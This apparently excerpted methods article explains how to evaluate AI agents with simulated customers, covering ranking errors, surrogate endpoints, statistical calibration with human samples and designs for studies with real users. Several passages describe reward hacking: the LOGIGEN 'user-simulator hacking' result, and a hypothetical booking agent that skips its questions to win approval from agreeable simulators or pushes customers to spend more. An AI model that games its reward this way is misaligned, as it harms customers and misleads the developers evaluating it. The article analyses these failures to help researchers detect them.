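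Researchers could test directly whether an agent behaves differently when it believes the customer is a program. They would keep the task and the simulated customer's replies the same, but tell the agent in some conversations that the customer is a program and in others that it is a person. Even if the agent's behaviour changed, they would still have to find out how often it concludes that the customer is a program without being told.

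## What can be concluded from a study that used simulated humans?

Suppose a developer runs a booking agent through 1,000 conversations with simulated customers, and the agent completes 78% of the tasks. The developer could draw four conclusions from this, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent can handle this simulator | the simulated conversations |
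| The agent would also beat a rival with people | results with people for both agents, or a record of the simulator ranking similar agents correctly |
| The agent would complete about x% of tasks with people | human results on a random sample of the tasks |
| People would get what they want | people with goals of their own, and a later check on whether they are still satisfied |

### What simulated conversations can establish alone

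The 78% is direct evidence for the first conclusion. Zhou and colleagues say such a result shows only that the agent can handle how this particular simulator gives out details, responds to errors and judges the outcome. A result that holds across several simulators is less likely to depend on one model or prompt, but Zhou and colleagues say this can't replace checking the result with real people.

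The first conclusion is often all a developer needs for debugging, because a fault in the agent is worth fixing even if few real customers would trigger it. Some simulators are better at finding such faults than others. *VISTA* (2026) compares simulated users that operate a product through its programming interface, its screen, or both. Those that used both found up to 42% more unique agent failures.

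A run without failures is weaker evidence than a failure. If 1,000 simulated conversations produce no unauthorized payments, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate with this simulator is below about 0.3%, but this sets no upper limit on the rate with real customers.

Simulation is also the right tool for a first test when a mistake could cost customers money or harm patients. If the agent fails, that is a good reason to stop, and if it passes, that is a reason to move on to a small, supervised trial with people. Passing doesn't show that the agent is safe.

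Hullman and colleagues see a similar role for simulation in planning research. A researcher can try out a study on simulated participants to find confusing instructions, or check whether the planned analysis still works when the data break its assumptions. People then take part in the study itself, so the final result doesn't come from the simulator, though an unrealistic one may waste some effort.

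### Does the winner in simulation also win with people?

A simulator that overrates every agent equally still ranks them correctly. But even small errors can reverse the order if they favour one agent, as might happen when one agent asks questions before booking and another books immediately.

| Agent | Success with people | Success with simulator | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first | 66% | 63% | −3 |
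| Books immediately | 62% | 65% | +3 |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 0 |

The simulator is exactly right on average and only 3 points off for each agent, yet it picks the wrong one. For any two agents A and B,

simulated difference = human difference + (error for A − error for B)

which here is 4 + (−3 − 3) = −2. A simulated customer that gives every detail at the start could easily cause errors like these, because the first agent's questions would gain it nothing.

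Good calibration with one agent doesn't establish that a simulator can rank several. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that its simulator, MIMESIS-9B, had a calibration error of 6.9 points on τ-bench, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. That is lower than the 8.1 points that Zhou and colleagues found between groups of people. But MIMESIS-9B was the worst at ranking agents of the six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared. The two tests used different tasks, so their results don't conflict, but a developer who relied on the first to choose between agents could be badly misled.

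The direct evidence for a simulator's ranking is how well the simulator has ranked similar systems before. This evidence is often imprecise because researchers have few systems to compare. *AutoSim* (2026) used a simulated user to rank twelve search systems, and compared the result with a reference ranking based on relevance judgements from NIST, the American standards institute. The rank correlation was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.90. If there were no ties, the simulator put about 55 of the 66 possible pairs of systems in the same order as the reference ranking, with an interval from 43 to 63. The reference ranking measures how relevant the search results were, which may differ from how satisfied people would be after using each system.

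A simulator that ranks one kind of system well may not do so for another. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) compared simulated users with real users' satisfaction. Its better simulator generally ranked systems correctly when they shared an underlying architecture, but had trouble ranking a more diverse set. Large differences in quality make ranking easier, as SimulatorArena's results suggested, but differences in design can make it harder because the simulator's errors may then vary more between systems.

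Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. The smaller human study can confirm a large difference but not a small one. In the example, the real difference is 4 points, but with 100 human conversations per agent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The developer would need about 1,150 conversations per agent to reduce the standard error to 2 points, half the real difference, or somewhat fewer if both agents worked on the same tasks.

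### When the score improves and the outcome gets worse

Developers also use simulators to decide whether a change has improved an agent. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as survival.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion is that once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received tells you nothing more about their outcome. In simplified form,

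P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This is much stricter than requiring the surrogate to correlate with the outcome. Suppose the developer trains the booking agent to win approval from agreeable simulated customers. The old and new versions of the agent each attempt the same 100 tasks, once with simulated customers and once with people. The training is the treatment, the simulated customer's approval is the surrogate, and the outcome is whether the person gets a suitable booking.

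| Version | Tasks approved in simulation | Suitable for the person, among approved tasks | Suitable for the person, among the rest | Suitable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 60 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 65 |
| After training | 90 | 50 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 51 |

With both versions of the agent, people are far more likely to get a suitable booking on the tasks that the simulated customer approved. But training raises approval by 20 points and lowers the number of suitable bookings by 14. Approved tasks end in a suitable booking 86% of the time before training and only 56% afterwards, so Prentice's criterion fails. This could happen if the agent learned to skip its questions about luggage and present the first flight with confidence, since an agreeable customer would approve anyway. Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods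 to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes it as a danger even for surrogates that appear to meet Prentice's criteria.

In the clearest experiment on training, reported in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, researchers trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing chatbot earned higher rewards in its simulated conversations, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points), which shows no detectable benefit or harm. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58.1% of the time (±3.8 points).

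A benchmark based on real users' requests ranked the assistants similarly but was more favourable to the first, which beat the untrained version 55.4% of the time. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and was not statistically significant in maths or coding. The researchers suggest that success in maths and coding depends mainly on solving the problem, while the other tasks depend on adapting to what the user wants. Using a larger model as the role-playing user didn't help.

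*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an actual decline in an agent's performance, though with a different simulator rather than with people. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent earned higher rewards in training, but its performance with the other simulator rose and then fell. *LOGIGEN* calls this "user-simulator hacking". Testing an agent with a simulator it hasn't trained with is therefore an inexpensive way to detect the problem, though it could miss habits that all the simulators share. It is plausible, but not yet established, that agreeable simulated users can make an agent worse for people.

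Prentice's standard is probably unrealistic, as *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* notes. A more practical test is whether improvements in simulation have matched improvements with people across many past changes. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) applied this test to 67 comparisons from Amazon's marketing. In each comparison, Amazon had randomly shown real customers one of two versions, such as two banners, and recorded how many clicked. The researchers built 1,000 simulated customers per comparison, each based on a real participant, and had a language model predict whether each would click on either version.

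The simulator predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of cases, but it tended to predict increases, and always predicting an increase would have been right 57% of the time. The real effects were also so small and noisy that repeating a comparison with real customers would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero therefore don't consider the 70% clear evidence that the simulator could tell good changes from bad ones. The simulator also greatly overestimated the size of the effects. Comparisons with larger effects would be a fairer test of whether it can predict direction, but developers often have to decide about changes with small effects.

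### Correcting the success rate with a human sample

To estimate the success rate with people, the developer has to deal with the simulator's errors. Hullman and colleagues contrast two approaches. In informal validation, a researcher shows that simulated and human results agree in one setting, then uses simulated results from a related setting without correcting them. In statistical calibration, the researcher collects some human results in the setting under study and uses them to correct the simulated ones.

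Close agreement in informal validation can be misleading. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a simulator's errors differ systematically between the groups a researcher compares, even if the errors cancel out overall.

Matching the average success rate may also be weak evidence that a simulator reproduces individual conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) checks separately whether simulated and real users fail on the same tasks and for the same reasons. When Llama played the user, the version without a persona came closest to the human success rate of 61%, ahead of all the methods designed to imitate particular users. A developer who looked only at this rate might choose the simulator that had the least information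 about the users.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a widely used form of statistical calibration. Let H be 1 if the agent succeeds at a task with a person and 0 if it fails, and let F be the same for the simulator. The average human result equals the average simulated result plus the average difference between them:

E[H] = E[F] + E[H − F]

The developer can estimate E[F] from many cheap simulated runs, and E[H − F] from a smaller number of tasks run both ways. With N simulated runs and n shared tasks,

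estimate = (simulated mean over N runs) + (human mean − simulated mean over n shared tasks)

In the example, the agent completed 78% of 1,000 tasks with the simulator. Suppose the developer takes another 100 tasks from the same pool and runs each once with the simulator and once with a person. If the agent completes 77% with the simulator and 64% with people, the corrected estimate of its completion rate with people is 78 + (64 − 77) = 65%.

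This correction removes the simulator's average bias, however large, if the shared tasks are a random sample from the same pool. If the developer oversamples hard tasks, the calculation must weight them by their share of the pool. The correction applies only to this agent. A gap of 13 points for one version may be 5 or 25 for the next, especially if the developer trained the new version with the simulator.

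Removing the bias can make the estimate noisier. If the simulated runs are independent of one another, its variance is

(σ_H² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Hσ_F)/n + σ_F²/N

where σ_H² and σ_F² are the variances of the human and simulated outcomes, and ρ is their correlation across tasks. For a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), so here σ_H is 0.48 and σ_F is about 0.42. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points. The 100 human conversations alone would have given an estimate of 64% with a standard error of 4.8 points. The simulator made the estimate worse because its results on the shared tasks added more noise than information. In this example, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 for the correction to improve on the human results alone.

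Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this by adding a weight λ that determines how much the simulator counts:

estimate = human mean + λ × (simulated mean over N runs − simulated mean over n shared tasks)

At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the simulator, and at λ = 1 it is the same as before. The best weight is ρσ_H / (σ_F(1 + n/N)), or about 0.31 here, which gives an estimate of 64.3%. The variance is then the variance of the human results alone multiplied by

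1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N) = 1 − 0.09/1.1 ≈ 0.92

The simulator therefore reduces the variance by about 8%, as much as about nine extra human conversations would. At the prices Dou and colleagues reported for maths tutoring and writing, the 1,100 simulated conversations would cost about $110, while nine more human ones would cost $45 to $63.

Even this small benefit depends on choosing the weight well, and developers must estimate the weight from the same few human results (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *No Free Lunch*). For normally distributed outcomes and unlimited simulated data, the paper proves that the method beats human results alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of shared tasks. Estimating the weight on one half of the data and applying it to the other avoids bias when outcomes aren't normally distributed, but it raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2). With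 100 shared tasks, this higher threshold is 0.14, so a correlation of 0.3 is enough. With 20 tasks, it is 0.35, so adding simulated data at the same correlation would make the estimate less accurate than using human results alone.

Gains in real studies have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which improved precision by no more than 1,275 additional human decisions would have. A better simulator would help much more. One with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the variance in the booking example by 58%. The developer could also run each shared task several times with the simulator and average the results, which would reduce chance variation in the simulated results but not in the human ones.

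Hut and Masoero tried a correction that needed no human results from the change being tested. They compared their simulator's predictions with customers' behaviour before each test, then used the difference to adjust its predictions for the test. On 16 of the comparisons, this reduced the squared error of the predicted effects about 77-fold. The original predictions had been far too large, so much of the improvement may have come from shrinking them. Data from before a change can show how often customers usually click, but not how they will respond to the change, such as whether they will like a new banner.

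### What no correction can add

The participants in both τ-bench comparisons played assigned customers. If the developer's 100 participants do the same, the corrected 65% estimates the agent's success with people who have been given a goal. The success rate with people who bring their own goals includes another term:

E[H_own] = E[F] + E[H_assigned − F] + E[H_own − H_assigned]

The shared tasks give an estimate of the second term but no information about the third. The third term could be negative or positive, because real customers may be less sure what they want but know their own circumstances better. Recruiting 10,000 people to play assigned customers would reduce the standard error of the human results from 4.8 points to about 0.5, but the developer would still know nothing about the third term.

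H_own also needs a definition of success. If a customer's preferences form during the conversation, it isn't safe to define success by either her opening request or her approval at the end.

### Studies that let people form preferences

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose three tiers of evaluation: tests of the AI system alone for basic screening, simulated humans for quickly improving how it works with people, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They would exclude simulated humans from the last tier because current ones probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and the variety of real users. This division is sensible, but studies with real participants also vary in how much room they leave for people to form preferences.

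| Study design | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| People with assigned goals | real wording, patience and mistakes | what they would want for themselves |
| People with their own goals, but no purchase | preferences that develop during the conversation | whether they would act on them |
| People spending their own money | choices with consequences | whether they will be glad of the choice |
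| Repeated sessions | preferences that settle or change with experience | whether people have changed or only learned to use the agent |
| Follow-up after the event | satisfaction and regret | how much is due to luck |

A travel study could combine most of these. Researchers would recruit people who already plan to take a trip, record what they say they want, and randomly assign them to one of two agents. Participants would book with their own money but could switch to another flight without charge for two days. The researchers would ask whether they regretted their choice after those two days and again after the trip. If one agent's customers bought more expensive flights and switched or regretted their choice more often, this would suggest the agent had pushed them to spend more. If they spent more and were still pleased after the trip, the agent might have helped them discover something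 they valued.

Such a study would be expensive, because researchers would need nearly 700 travellers per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in regret from 10% to 15%. Regret is also an imperfect measure, because a delayed flight can spoil a good choice and people often defend a bad one. Random assignment should spread bad luck about equally between the two groups, but it doesn't settle whether the traveller's judgement before the conversation, at booking or after the trip should count most. The eight rules that Carroll and colleagues compared show how hard that question is.

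Data from everyday use are cheaper to collect, and users bring their own goals. But Amazon's comparisons recorded only clicks, so a customer who clicked on a banner and later regretted the purchase still counted as a success. Kulveit and colleagues also point to analyses of real conversations with AI systems, in which users choose tasks they think suit the system. A high success rate in such data may therefore partly reflect that users have learned to avoid tasks they think unsuitable.

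### What a study should report

Medical researchers have a reporting checklist for trials that use surrogate endpoints, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. A short equivalent for studies with simulated humans could ask for the following:

1. Which of the four conclusions the study is meant to support.
2. The model that plays the human, its version and full instructions, where its goals come from, whether they can change, and when it can leave.
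3. How the researchers checked the simulator, and whether their scores would have detected faults such as approving broken work.
4. Who the human participants were, how the researchers chose their tasks, and whether the participants had goals of their own.
5. Each agent's results with people and with the simulator, with margins of error, and whether the ranking stayed the same.
6. Whether any agent trained with the simulator used to test it, and how it performed with a different one.
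7. Who judged success and when, and how the study counted people who left early or changed their minds.

A developer looking only for faults in an agent can leave out the items about human participants. Someone who claims that an agent gives people what they want needs all seven items, and needs human participants who were making decisions of their own.
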